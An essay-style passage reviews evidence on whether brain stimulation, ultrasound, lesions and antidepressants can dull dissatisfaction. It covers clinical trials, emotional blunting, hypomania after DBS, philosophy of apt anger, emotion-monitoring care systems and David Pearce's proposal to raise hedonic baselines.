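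In a capsulotomy, surgeons interrupt fibres in the internal capsule that connect the frontal lobes to deeper brain structures. They can do this with high-intensity focused ultrasound, which heats the tissue until it dies, without opening the skull or using general anaesthesia. *Neuroethical implications of focused ultrasound for neuropsychiatric illness* (Asher, Hyun and colleagues, 2023) cites two small studies of ultrasound lesions. In one, 4 of 6 patients with OCD and 2 of 6 with depression responded. In the other, 7 of 11 patients with OCD responded. Symptoms eased within days or weeks, and the improvement lasted at least a year. Some people's skulls block too much of the ultrasound for the treatment to work, which ruled out four patients in the largest trial.

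Asher and colleagues also cite a 2021 analysis of 38 studies, in which 56 per cent of OCD patients responded to lesions of various kinds and 57 per cent to DBS. Small lesions therefore look about as effective as electrodes, though the comparison is rough because it pools results from different patients. Response was measured on symptom scales, so we can't tell from these rates whether patients' problems shrank or patients came to mind them less. The main practical difference is that doctors can't adjust a lesion after surgery, as they can DBS.

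### Deep brain stimulation

DBS works rather like an adjustable lesion. Clinicians choose which electrode contacts to use and set the strength and frequency of the pulses. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) note that high-frequency stimulation had the same clinical effect as lesions in movement disorders, so researchers often think of it as inhibiting its target, though they call this a simplification.

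Andres Lozano and Helen Mayberg first used deep brain stimulation (DBS) for depression in 2005. They stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the frontal lobes that is important for mood. Other teams tried the nucleus accumbens, which responds to rewards, and the fibres around it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) collected the results. A response to treatment usually means that a patient's score on a depression scale has at least halved.

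| Target | Patients treated | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Subcallosal cingulate | 20 | 12 of 20 at 6 months |
| Subcallosal cingulate | 17 | 11 of 12 at 2 years |
| Anterior limb of the internal capsule | 15 | 7 of 15 at 6 months |
| Anterior limb of the internal capsule | 25 | 10 of 25 at 12 months |
| Nucleus accumbens | 10 | 5 of 10 at 12 months |
| Medial forebrain bundle | 7 | 6 of 7 within 6 months |
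| Ventral capsule and ventral striatum | 15 | 3 of 15 within 16 weeks |

The two best results are weaker than they look. The figure of 11 out of 12 leaves out five of the 17 people treated. If none of those five responded, the response rate falls from 92 to 65 per cent. The medial forebrain bundle study had seven patients, and two of the three people who wrote the review had helped develop or test that target.

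The worst result in the table comes from a randomised trial at several hospitals. Its control group had the same implant with the current left off for the 16 weeks, and 2 of those 14 patients responded. BROADEN, a larger trial of stimulation at the subcallosal cingulate, had a similar outcome. After six months, about 20 per cent of the 60 patients with active stimulation had responded, against 17 per cent of the 30 without it, and the sponsor stopped the trial early.

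These failures suggest that much of the improvement in the other studies came from something besides the current, such as hope or the close attention of a medical team. Spontaneous recovery seems a less likely explanation, because in one of the accumbens studies the patients' current episode of depression had lasted an average of 10.8 years. The controlled trials may also have ended too soon. About half of the BROADEN patients had responded after two years of stimulation, though by then everyone knew the device was on.

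The Amsterdam team that treated 25 patients handled this problem differently, by first spending up to a year finding the best settings for each patient. They then switched the devices on and off without telling patients when they were on. Sixteen patients took part in this phase, and their depression scores were clearly lower with the current on. So stimulation probably relieves depression in some people once clinicians have found suitable settings. The trial is weaker evidence of how often a new patient will benefit, because this phase did not include patients who had dropped out or could not tolerate a period without stimulation.

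It is harder to say whether DBS changes baseline, responsiveness or concern. The OCD patients in Amsterdam became more responsive in some ways, including the woman who cried when she saw her husband's tears. But Yaakub and colleagues found that DBS reduced responsiveness to reward in three women with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for severe anorexia. About ten minutes after the team switched the devices on or off, the women played a game in which they learned which symbols brought rewards. With the current on, rewards influenced their next choice less, and they picked the best symbol less often. However, their sensitivity to reward was unusually high with the device off, and the current lowered it to roughly that of healthy people. So a drop in responsiveness may return some patients to normal, though it may be a loss for others.

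### Closed-loop stimulation

Most DBS devices deliver current continuously. A closed-loop device records brain activity and stimulates when it detects a pattern that tends to accompany symptoms. In 2021, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with severe depression whose implant monitored her amygdala and delivered a few seconds of current near the nucleus accumbens when it detected such a pattern. Her depression lifted quickly, but one case without a comparison does not show that the device works in general.

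Closed-loop stimulation could in principle weaken dissatisfaction more selectively than the older methods. In the earlier example, a device that acted only on bad days might raise the woman's mood from 3 to 5 and leave her good days at 7. She would still enjoy good news, but bad news would no longer lower her mood. Whether this would be a treatment or a loss depends on what triggered the device. If it could not distinguish an episode of depression from justified unhappiness about her marriage, it would raise her mood in both cases.

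### Antidepressants

The most common antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, slow the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger, leaving more of it between nerve cells. This happens within hours, but mood usually takes weeks to improve, so the extra serotonin cannot be the whole explanation. One theory is that the drugs first make people interpret ambiguous things, such as a neutral face, a little more favourably, and that their mood improves as these interpretations accumulate. If that is right, the drugs change what a person takes to be wrong as well as how bad it feels.

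Doctors can adjust the dose of a drug but cannot restrict its effects to one circuit, because it reaches the whole brain. Some patients become more responsive because they recover their interest in life, while others report emotional blunting, which makes them less responsive.

### Low-intensity ultrasound

Low-intensity focused ultrasound can reach deep brain regions without surgery. A device on the head sends sound waves through the skull to converge on a small area. The pressure probably opens channels in nerve cell membranes, which makes the cells more or less likely to fire. Prasad, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, explain that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism. Brief pulses with long gaps tend to excite cells and longer or denser ones tend to quiet them, but researchers need more human data before they can rely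 on this. Operators can set the frequency, length, spacing and intensity of the pulses, but they do not yet know how best to use all these options.

Prasad and colleagues review several trials in which some patients received a sham treatment. In a trial of 24 people with mild to moderate depression, worry fell slightly after five 30-second sessions, but depression did not change, and the groups no longer differed a month later. Another trial, in which 26 patients took part and treatment targeted the outer part of the left frontal lobe, had better results. Just over half of the treated patients had responded two weeks after the last session.

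Another 22 patients received ultrasound to the subcallosal cingulate. Among those who completed the trial as planned, real stimulation reduced sadness immediately and depression scores after 24 hours, but the difference had disappeared by the seventh day. When the researchers included all the patients in the analysis, they found no significant benefit. In a small study of the same region without a sham group, five patients' depression scores improved by an average of 61 per cent, but most of that gain disappeared within four to five weeks.

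*Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026) describes a study in which people with severe opioid addiction received ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens. Their craving in response to drug cues fell by about 90 per cent, and urine tests suggested that 7 of 8 were abstinent after 30 days and 5 of 8 after 90. No results from sham-controlled trials have been published yet. Even if such trials confirm the effect, craving is a form of "wanting", so a person who craves heroin less is not necessarily more content.

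### Ultrasound in healthy volunteers

Healthy people provide a clearer test of whether ultrasound can raise an ordinary mood, because patients can feel better when their illness eases. Yaakub and colleagues' main experiment tested 26 healthy adults in three sessions each. The team aimed ultrasound at the left nucleus accumbens in one session and at part of the anterior cingulate cortex in another. In the third, they only played the sound of the device. Stimulation lasted 80 seconds, with five 20-millisecond pulses a second, or 8 seconds of ultrasound in total. Over roughly the next hour, participants played the same kind of game as the women with anorexia, in which three symbols brought rewards with different probabilities and the best one changed every 25 turns.

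After stimulation of the accumbens, participants were more likely to choose a symbol again if it had just brought a reward. They also learned faster from rewards, but no faster from turns without one. These changes helped them settle on the best symbol, but also made them return to a poor symbol after a lucky win, even when a better one was available.

A simple version of the learning model shows why this matters for dissatisfaction. Let the learning rate, the fraction of the way an estimate moves towards each new result, be a after a reward, which counts as 1, and b after none, which counts as 0. If the chance of a reward is p, the learner's estimate V of a symbol's value eventually hovers around

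V = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If a and b are equal, V equals p, so she values each symbol correctly. If a is twice b, to take an illustrative case, a symbol that pays off 30 per cent of the time seems to her to pay off 46 per cent of the time, and one that pays off 80 per cent of the time seems to pay off 89 per cent. She still prefers the better symbol, but she overestimates the worse one by about half, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 43. Someone who learned about jobs or relationships in this way might be less dissatisfied with a poor one, whether or not her mood had changed.

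Results from the game cannot show whether the volunteers felt happier. The effects also depend on the ultrasound settings. In *Non-invasive suppression of the human nucleus accumbens (NAc) with transcranial focused ultrasound* (2024), Peng, Connolly and colleagues tried to quiet the same region in ten healthy adults, whereas Yaakub and colleagues believe their own settings excited it.

In experiments, stimulating the amygdala has not simply made people calmer either. In *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound Targeting the Amygdala*, 21 healthy adults aged 48 to 79 reported feeling more aroused by unpleasant pictures after stimulation, and their hearts beat faster between trials. Their anxiety did not change significantly. In *Low-intensity focused ultrasound to human amygdala reveals a causal role* (Algermissen, Rascu and colleagues, 2026), volunteers became more inclined to approach people with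 neutral, ambiguous expressions, but reacted more slowly to both neutral and happy faces. Being more willing to approach strangers might improve someone's life or expose her to people she should avoid.

### What companies are building

Motif Neurotech, a Houston company, wants to treat depression with a blueberry-sized implant. It would sit in the dura, the outermost membrane around the brain, so surgeons would not have to expose the brain. According to Popular Science, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a trial in about 10 people whose severe depression has not improved with several kinds of treatment. The researchers will follow them for 12 months.

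Patients would wear a baseball cap that wirelessly triggers the implant to stimulate a brain network involved in planning and self-control, possibly for several 10-to-20-minute sessions a day. Motif's chief executive, Jacob Robinson, has compared his goal for the technology to a continuous glucose monitor for diabetes. The comparison is generous at this stage, because a glucose monitor measures something doctors already know how to interpret. Ten patients are enough to reveal common safety problems and perhaps hint at a benefit, but too few to establish how well the device works.

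Grey Matter Neurosciences, in Toronto, has built an ultrasound helmet with 2,048 transmitters and a camera in the chin guard that tracks its position. Scott (2026), in *Grey Matter unveils depression-fighting ultrasound helmet*, reports that the company plans to test the helmet in patients for the first time, in a clinical study of people with treatment-resistant depression, and eventually wants patients to use the technology at home. The company believes that ultrasound can normalise the brain networks involved in depression.

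Both companies aim to treat an illness. Nudge, an American company also developing ultrasound devices, has announced a broader goal. In *Our Mission, Technology, and Approach* (2025), it lists addiction, chronic pain and anxiety as its first targets, but says that in the longer term everyone could use the technology for purposes such as "improving mood, focus, and memory". The company has built a helmet for use inside an MRI scanner and hopes to follow it with a device as easy to use as headphones.

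Nudge cites an early version of the study by Yaakub and colleagues as evidence that ultrasound can influence the nucleus accumbens. The study supports the claim that ultrasound can reach the region and alter choices, but a change in choices over an hour is very different from a lasting improvement in mood.

Nobody has shown that any of these methods makes healthy people lastingly content. The ultrasound experiments in volunteers measured effects over a single session, and the longest studies of electrodes and lesions followed people with serious illnesses. To find out, researchers would have to stimulate healthy people repeatedly, compare them with others who received sham stimulation, and follow both groups for months or years. They would also have to record how participants reacted to good and bad events.

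## What people stop noticing

If dissatisfaction works as feedback, people who feel less of it should miss more problems. To test this, researchers would have to weaken unpleasant feelings in healthy people, without changing their circumstances, and see what they overlooked. A Danish drug trial did part of this. Most of the other evidence comes from people whose illness, surgery or brain damage changed several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which effects came from the missing feeling.

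### A month on an antidepressant

Between May 2020 and October 2021, researchers in Copenhagen gave healthy adults either a placebo or the antidepressant escitalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), for about 26 days. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers who tested them knew who was getting the drug. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) compared 32 people on escitalopram with 34 on placebo.

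One task was a guessing game in which one option was usually right, until the better option changed without warning. The researchers fitted a learning model to the volunteers' choices, with one learning rate for rewards and another for punishments. A separate number, reinforcement sensitivity, determined how strongly a person's estimates of the options influenced her next choice. A simple model of this kind is:

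P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (V_A − V_B)))

- P(A) is the chance that she chooses option A over option B.
- V_A and V_B are her current estimates of what the options are worth.
- s is her reinforcement sensitivity.

Suppose, with our own numbers, that she values A at 0.7 and B at 0.4. If her sensitivity, s, is 6, she picks A 86 per cent of the time. If s is 3, she picks it 71 per cent of the time, although her estimates are the same. So low sensitivity makes a person act less consistently on a difference she has noticed, while a low learning rate makes her slower to notice it.

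*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports on another game from the same trial, with 32 people in each group. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and chose between pairs of abstract pictures. In some pairs, one picture won money 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, while in other pairs the pictures lost money at those rates. The table gives the escitalopram group's average minus the placebo group's.

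| | Guessing game (2023) | Winning money (2025) | Avoiding losses (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for rewards | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Learning rate for punishments | less than 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Reinforcement sensitivity | −2.77 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Only two of these differences are credibly different from zero. In the guessing game, people on the drug had lower reinforcement sensitivity (90 per cent interval −5.29 to −0.40). When avoiding losses, they learned more slowly from punishment (−0.31 to −0.01). Each effect appeared in only one of the two games, even though nearly the same people played both. The papers report 12 such comparisons, including three of how much volunteers stuck with a choice regardless of its result. With 90 per cent intervals, we should expect roughly one to exclude zero by chance.

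A third game gives some support to the finding on sensitivity. Volunteers made a first choice, which usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and then a second choice, which might bring a reward. Langley and colleagues found that rewards had less influence on whether people on escitalopram repeated their first choice (regression coefficient −0.34, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.57 to −0.11).

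In the raw averages, almost all of this difference came from turns on which the first choice led to the unusual place and was followed by a reward. After those turns, people on placebo repeated their first choice 88 per cent of the time, and people on the drug 81 per cent. After every other kind of turn, the groups were within about one percentage point of each other. But switching is often the better move after a reward in the unusual place, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back there. So the difference is not clear evidence that people were overlooking something they needed to see.

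Trials of similar drugs have also produced conflicting results. Langley and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Michely and colleagues in which a week on an SSRI increased learning from punishment and reduced learning from reward. In a 2017 study by Scholl and colleagues, two weeks on an SSRI improved both kinds of learning. The results may differ because of how long people took the drugs, since some effects on the brain take two weeks or more to appear, but the studies also used different games.

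The volunteers on escitalopram chose the better picture as often as those on placebo, and did about as well on tests of memory, attention and self-control. The trial provides some evidence that the drug slightly weakens the influence of feedback on healthy people's choices, but no evidence that it made anyone miss a problem. Games played for small sums of money might not reveal such an effect, because volunteers have little reason to be dissatisfied with losing a few coins.

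### Emotional blunting

Many patients on antidepressants say their feelings have become weaker. In *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments* (2017), Goodwin, Price and colleagues surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and 46 per cent reported some emotional blunting. In *Adverse emotional and interpersonal effects* (2014), Read, Cartwright and Gibson surveyed 1,829 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants. Sixty per cent said they had felt emotionally numb, and 39 per cent said they had cared less about other people. Most respondents also said the drugs had reduced their depression.

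We cannot tell from these figures how much blunting the drugs cause, because depression can also make people feel numb. In the survey by Goodwin and colleagues, people whose depression remained more severe reported more blunting, so some of them were probably describing their illness. If 46 per cent of people on a drug feel blunted, and 30 per cent of equally depressed people would feel blunted without it, the drug accounts for only 16 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the real difference from a survey of only people who took the drug. Researchers would have to ask patients about blunting before and after treatment, and compare them with patients on placebo.

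The Copenhagen volunteers were healthy, so depression cannot explain their results. Langley and colleagues suggest that lower reinforcement sensitivity may be part of what patients call blunting. They inferred the lower sensitivity mainly from the games. Only the questionnaire about sexual function showed a significant effect of the drug.

In interviews for *Emotional side-effects of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (2009), some patients told Price, Cole and Goodwin that they had stopped caring about things that used to matter to them. The patients described both helpful and harmful effects on their lives. Both are plausible, because the same loss of feeling could let one woman discuss her marriage calmly for the first time and let another ignore problems in hers for years.

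### Hypomania after brain stimulation

Stronger evidence shows that a raised mood can hide problems from people with Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Surgeons often treat it with DBS of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. One part of the nucleus helps control movement, and another is connected to circuits involved in emotion. Too much current in the second part may raise the patient's mood abnormally.

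*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) puts the frequency of this side effect at about 4 to 15 per cent. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reports it in 9 of 82 patients (11 per cent) and adds that such episodes rarely meet the formal criteria for mania or hypomania. Most episodes are therefore milder than the cases doctors choose to write up.

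The man whom Coutinho and colleagues describe was 73 and had no history of mental illness. He noticed the first of his three episodes himself and told his doctors that he felt "hyper" and had been impulsive at home. The second began 15 minutes after a clinician changed his settings. He became agitated and could not stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise that he was being impulsive. He later grabbed a waitress in a restaurant.

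Two weeks after his settings had been corrected, the doctors filmed him during a test. He filled in a questionnaire on which a lower score means a better mood. His score fell from 43 to −4 when they switched on an additional contact low in the left electrode. This was the best mood he reported in the session, but it was also when he behaved worst, pacing about, squatting in a corner and grabbing an examiner by the leg. When they restored the previous settings, he became fairly calm again and his score returned to 46.

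The neurosurgeon Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, warns that hypomania can look like recovery on scales of depression and quality of life. The patient and the surgeon may be happy with the result while the family is dismayed. Relatives have told him of reckless behaviour long after the operation, and he has seen patients become aggressive or contemptuous towards their spouses. He points out that patients' own ratings are bound to miss that they have become less able to respond to other people's needs. His article is an opinion piece based largely on his own practice, so it cannot establish how often relatives notice a problem first.

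Research suggests that relatives can often help identify changes that patients miss, but they can miss changes too. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* warns that patients may be unaware of subtle or temporary changes and finds that relatives' reports add useful information. *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms* compared the carers of patients whose stimulation had caused psychiatric symptoms with other carers. Six weeks after surgery, the first group felt more burdened but did not rate the patients as significantly more impulsive. Carers may notice that life at home has become harder before they can say how the patient has changed.

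Lellis, Herbas and da Silva (2024), in *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, reviewed 11 studies and found cases of gambling and dangerous driving among patients with psychiatric symptoms. In one of the studies, with 14 participants, patients with deep brain stimulation were worse at recognising negative emotions in other people's faces. If that effect is general, a patient might not see from his family's faces that they are worried.

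Clinicians can usually end an episode by lowering the strength or frequency of the current or by moving it to a higher contact on the electrode. Lellis and colleagues describe a patient whose hypomania came under control within 48 hours after doctors reduced the frequency from 130 pulses a second to 5. Another man improved over three days when his doctors switched to a higher contact. But in a third man, mania with psychosis lasted six weeks after doctors switched the device off, and he needed hospital treatment and two drugs. Adjustment can also worsen a patient's movement. One patient's doctors had moved the stimulation lower because the higher position no longer controlled his movement.

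The effects depend heavily on where the current is delivered. According to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, stimulating the subthalamic nucleus shifted patients' emotional responses in a positive direction, and high-frequency stimulation through the lower contacts made them seek more risk. Yet in *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, stimulating the right subthalamic nucleus in 15 people made them take fewer risks in a card game. In one of the trials that Lellis and colleagues reviewed, DBS reduced impulse-control problems in 12 of 16 patients.

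These cases show that a person can feel unusually well and still judge his own actions poorly. They are weaker evidence about suppressing dissatisfaction, because hypomania also brings energy, confidence and a taste for risk. Someone who had only lost her dissatisfaction would have no particular urge to gamble. She would be more likely to leave things as they are, and her family might take much longer to notice.

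### Danger without fear, and losses without learning

A woman known as SM lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011) describes how Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her with a haunted house, scary films and a visit to an exotic pet shop. She had told them that she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one for about three minutes and repeatedly asked to touch larger and more dangerous ones. She reported almost no fear at any point.

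SM knew that snakes could be dangerous, but this did little to keep her away from them. People had threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. The researchers thought her lack of fear had probably helped get her into these situations. But she also lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, so we can't tell how many of these things would have happened anyway.

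We can learn only a limited amount about suppressing dissatisfaction from SM's case. She is one person, her brain had many years to adapt to the damage, and she could still feel sadness and anger. In 2013 the researchers found that she could even panic when they had her inhale air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. Fear also has to prompt action much faster than dissatisfaction does. Her life is evidence that knowing about a danger may be a poor substitute for fearing it, but it is much weaker evidence that knowing one has a bad job is a poor substitute for disliking it.

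Experiments with a card game get closer to slow decisions with delayed losses. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the game in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). Players draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card wins $100, but the losses total $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but the losses total $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Most healthy people start by trying all four decks and gradually move to the ones with smaller wins. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to the losing decks.

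In a 1997 experiment, the team also measured how much players sweated, as a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a losing deck, but the patients did not. Three of the six patients could eventually say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Damasio proposed that the body's emotional reactions mark some options as bad, and that people decide poorly without these signals.

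Two later papers weaken this explanation. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to favour them, so they might not need a bodily signal to guide them. Fellows and Farah (2005) noted that the losing decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like these decks and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have had trouble revising a good first impression.

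That would still be a serious problem in life, because jobs and relationships often start well and go wrong later. But, as with lobotomy, the damage may have affected much more than feeling. So we can't infer from the card game or SM's history what would happen if someone's dissatisfaction weakened while the rest of her mind stayed intact.

### Anger at being wronged

In all these examples, the person fails to notice a problem that harms her or her family, and we judge the missing feeling by its consequences. Some philosophers argue that this leaves something out when other people cause the problem.

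In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan distinguishes the effects of anger from whether it is apt, meaning that it fits the situation. On her account, a person's anger is apt if someone has really committed a moral wrong, the person is angry because of that wrong, and the anger is in proportion to it. Critics of anger have often told victims of injustice that their anger is counterproductive because it alienates potential allies and provokes their opponents. Srinivasan replies that this concerns only the effects of anger. Apt anger can still make a person's life worse, just as a true belief can be depressing.

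It is harder to show why apt anger is worth having if it does no good. Srinivasan compares it to appreciating a work of art. Someone can know only from an expert that a painting is beautiful, and still lack something that a person moved by it has. Srinivasan thinks anger is similarly a way of appreciating an injustice, beyond knowing about it.

Suppose a woman's employer pays her less than the men who do the same work, and she can't afford to leave. Her anger keeps her awake and won't get her a rise. If Srinivasan is right, the woman would lose something by taking a drug that removed her anger, even if she slept better and remembered every detail of her pay. Srinivasan does not claim that this loss always outweighs the benefit. She argues that the woman has to choose between responding aptly to her unequal pay and looking after herself, and that forcing this choice on her is a further wrong,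 which Srinivasan calls affective injustice.

A hedonist would say that the woman loses nothing if she really feels better and would not have used her anger to improve her position. Martha Nussbaum, in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), objects that anger usually includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, which would not undo the harm. Srinivasan answers that angry people may want the wrongdoer to recognise what he did. Even if anger is a way of appreciating injustice, we might doubt that anyone needs to appreciate the same injustice every night for ten years.

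Archer and Mills extend the idea of affective injustice in *Anger, Affective Injustice, and Emotion Regulation* (2019), which examines what it takes for victims to control their anger. Victims might avoid places where people mistreat them, hide what they feel or try to see the mistreatment in a better light. All of these can harm them, and the last may lead them to underestimate the wrong. A pill might spare them much of the effort, but they could still underestimate the wrong.

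In *Affective Injustice and Fundamental Affective Goods* (2022), Francisco Gallegos defines affective injustice more broadly, as depriving people of emotional goods they are owed. He suggests these include feeling well and having emotions that fit one's situation. On this view, leaving the underpaid woman in misery and numbing her may each wrong her. Only fair pay would let her feel well and also have emotions that fit her situation.

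### How a complaint becomes a symptom

In July 1967, 43 people died in riots in Detroit. Two months later, *The Journal of the American Medical Association* published *Role of Brain Disease in Riots and Urban Violence*, a letter by the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin. They acknowledged that poverty, unemployment and bad housing contributed to the riots. But they noted that most people in the slums had not been violent, and asked what was different about those who had. They suggested that some rioters might have a brain disorder and called for research to identify and treat people who were easily provoked to violence.

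Explaining why one person rioted and her neighbour did not is different from explaining why there was a riot, and the letter moves from one question to the other. In a game of musical chairs, slow reactions may explain who is left standing, but someone is left standing only because there are too few chairs. Even if every rioter had had a brain disease, curing them would not have changed the housing or the policing.

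The letter also contained no evidence that brain disease was common among rioters. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to investigate the riots, reported in 1968 that the typical rioter was somewhat better educated than his neighbours who did not riot. He was usually underemployed or had a menial job, and he knew something about politics but deeply distrusted the political system. This description suggests a grievance more than a brain disease.

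Mark and Ervin treated people whose violence may have come from illness, including patients with epilepsy who had sudden attacks of rage. Treating a patient who wants such attacks to stop does not suppress a complaint, since he may have none. The mistake in the letter was looking for the same kind of cause in a crowd that had plenty to complain about.

A milder version of this problem arises in the care of old and disabled people. *Healthy and Happy?* (Hartmann, Rubeis and Primc, 2024) reviews 15 papers on systems that try to recognise the emotions of people who rely on monitoring technology to live independently. The systems use cameras, wristbands, headsets and sensors in a couch. Seven of the papers propose that the system should also respond, generally to make the person's emotions more positive. The couch adjusts the lighting. One robot offers a book, music or a glass of water when it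 detects a negative emotion. Another suggests going out or meeting people, and can alert a carer if the person's mood is low or they stay in bed too long.

None of this weakens anyone's capacity to feel dissatisfied, and Hartmann and colleagues think that changing the lights is probably harmless and not very effective. They are concerned that systems built to detect and correct negative emotions treat those emotions as the problem, even when they are a legitimate response to a person's situation. A woman who is becoming dependent on others, for example, may be sad or angry because she is losing the life she was used to. If every outburst brings a carer to the door, she may start hiding what she feels. And if she lacks company because the home has too few staff, a robot that suggests meeting people does not give her any.

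The systems may also be wrong about what she feels. Most infer emotions from faces or bodily signals, but people can smile when miserable and express the same emotion in different ways. Some learn what is normal for a person and flag departures from it, so a new and justified complaint could look like a sign of illness.

An alert could also help her. Some developers hope to detect mental illness early, and a resident who can't easily speak might be glad if someone came when she was distressed. But the benefit depends on how the carer responds. A carer who asks what is wrong may learn that the soup is always cold or that another resident frightens her. If the carer only tries to cheer her up, the alert has made her complaint easier to ignore.

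### When distress gets in the way

People in distress also miss problems, or see them clearly and do nothing. Witnesses to an armed robbery tend to look at the weapon and remember less about the robber's face. Someone who is frightened or miserable may likewise concentrate on one threat and neglect everything else, as some of the OCD patients in Amsterdam did before their treatment.

In *Effects of self-focused rumination on negative thinking and interpersonal problem solving* (1995), Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema asked some mildly depressed students to think about their feelings and themselves, and distracted others with neutral thoughts. The students who had dwelt on their feelings then came up with worse solutions to problems with other people. The distracted students did about as well as students who were not depressed, so a few minutes of relief improved their thinking even though nothing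 in their lives had changed.

Distress can also keep people from responding to a serious problem. In a 2006 study by Lyubomirsky and colleagues, women with breast cancer who tended to ruminate said they had waited longer before reporting their first symptoms to a doctor. The finding is uncertain because the women were recalling the delay afterwards. But a woman could plausibly be so frightened by a lump that she avoids finding out what it is.

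The best evidence that relief can help people change their circumstances comes from rural Pakistan. In *Maternal Depression, Women's Empowerment, and Parental Investment* (2020), Baranov, Bhalotra and colleagues followed up a randomised trial of talking therapy for women who had been depressed during pregnancy. Seven years later, the women who had received the therapy were less likely to be depressed than those in the comparison group and had more control over household money. Treating their depression had evidently not made them content with having less control.

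The therapy taught the women to question hopeless thoughts and plan what to do. An electrode or a drug would not do that by itself, so we can't assume that simply dulling their distress would have had the same result. But the trial is good evidence against the idea that people need to stay miserable to improve their position. Severe distress can make a problem harder to solve, and a woman who feels somewhat better may be more able to demand a change.

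## Whether the warning can be kept without the suffering

People in severe distress often solve their problems badly, but people may still need some milder feeling to notice that a problem exists. The philosopher David Pearce thinks this feeling need not be unpleasant. He agrees that bad feelings carry information, but proposes that higher and lower levels of happiness could carry it instead.

### Less bliss instead of pain

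In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay on his website HedWeb, Pearce argues that we are often discontented because restless, anxious ancestors left more descendants than contented ones. He told Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that calling suffering bad seems to him almost a tautology. He used to think ethical objections were the main obstacle to ending suffering, but now thinks the main obstacle is people's attachment to the way things are.

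Pearce places human feeling today on a scale from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, and would replace that range with one from +70 to +100. Someone whose business failed might drop from 95 to 75 and still feel far better than anyone does now. Pearce would do this mainly by editing genes and regards drugs as a stopgap. He wants to end involuntary suffering and asks what could justify forcing people to suffer once they have a choice.

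Pearce rejects the common objection that we need misery to appreciate happiness. He replies that nobody tells a person with lifelong depression that she isn't really suffering because she has nothing to compare it with. He adds that anyone who wants contrast could have it between pleasure and greater pleasure. He answers another common objection, that a happy life would be meaningless, by pointing out that depression is what tends to drain life of meaning. He expects that studying hyperthymic people, whose mood is naturally very high without being manic, would show the blessings of such a life and possibly its pitfalls.

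By contrast, a person whose electrode kept her in constant pleasure at +10 would feel the same whether her marriage was happy or miserable, so she could learn nothing about it from her mood. Gómez-Emilsson (2016) also notes in *Wireheading Done Right* that the brain counteracts many drugs, so each dose has less effect, and when the user stops she feels worse than she did before she started. Pearce would instead raise the level to which a person's mood returns, while still letting it rise and fall.

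### What survives on a smaller scale

Pearce's new range is wider than the old one, but nobody knows whether a brain can feel better than the best that people feel today. Suppose it can't. To get rid of everything unpleasant, we would then have to squeeze the range from −10 to +10 into, say, +2 to +10:

new feeling = 6 + 0.4 × old feeling

The table compares this with raising every feeling by 12, and with constant pleasure. The numbers are our own.

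| A woman's situation | Today | Squeezed | Raised by 12 | Constant pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her child dies | −10 | +2 | +2 | +10 |
| She has a bad job | −2 | +5.2 | +10 | +10 |
| An ordinary day | 0 | +6 | +12 | +10 |
| She has a better job | +3 | +7.2 | +15 | +10 |
| The best day of her life | +10 | +10 | +22 | +10 |

The squeezed scale keeps everything in the same order and in proportion, but the gaps shrink to 40 per cent of their old size, so the two jobs are 2 points apart instead of 5. The choice formula from the escitalopram trial predicts that, with a sensitivity of 0.5, she picks the better job 92 per cent of the time today, 73 per cent on the squeezed scale, and 50 per cent under constant pleasure. If every feeling goes up by 12, she still picks it 92 per cent of the time. She could also get back to 92 per cent on the squeezed scale if her sensitivity rose to 1.25, so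 that she cared as much about 2 points as she used to about 5.

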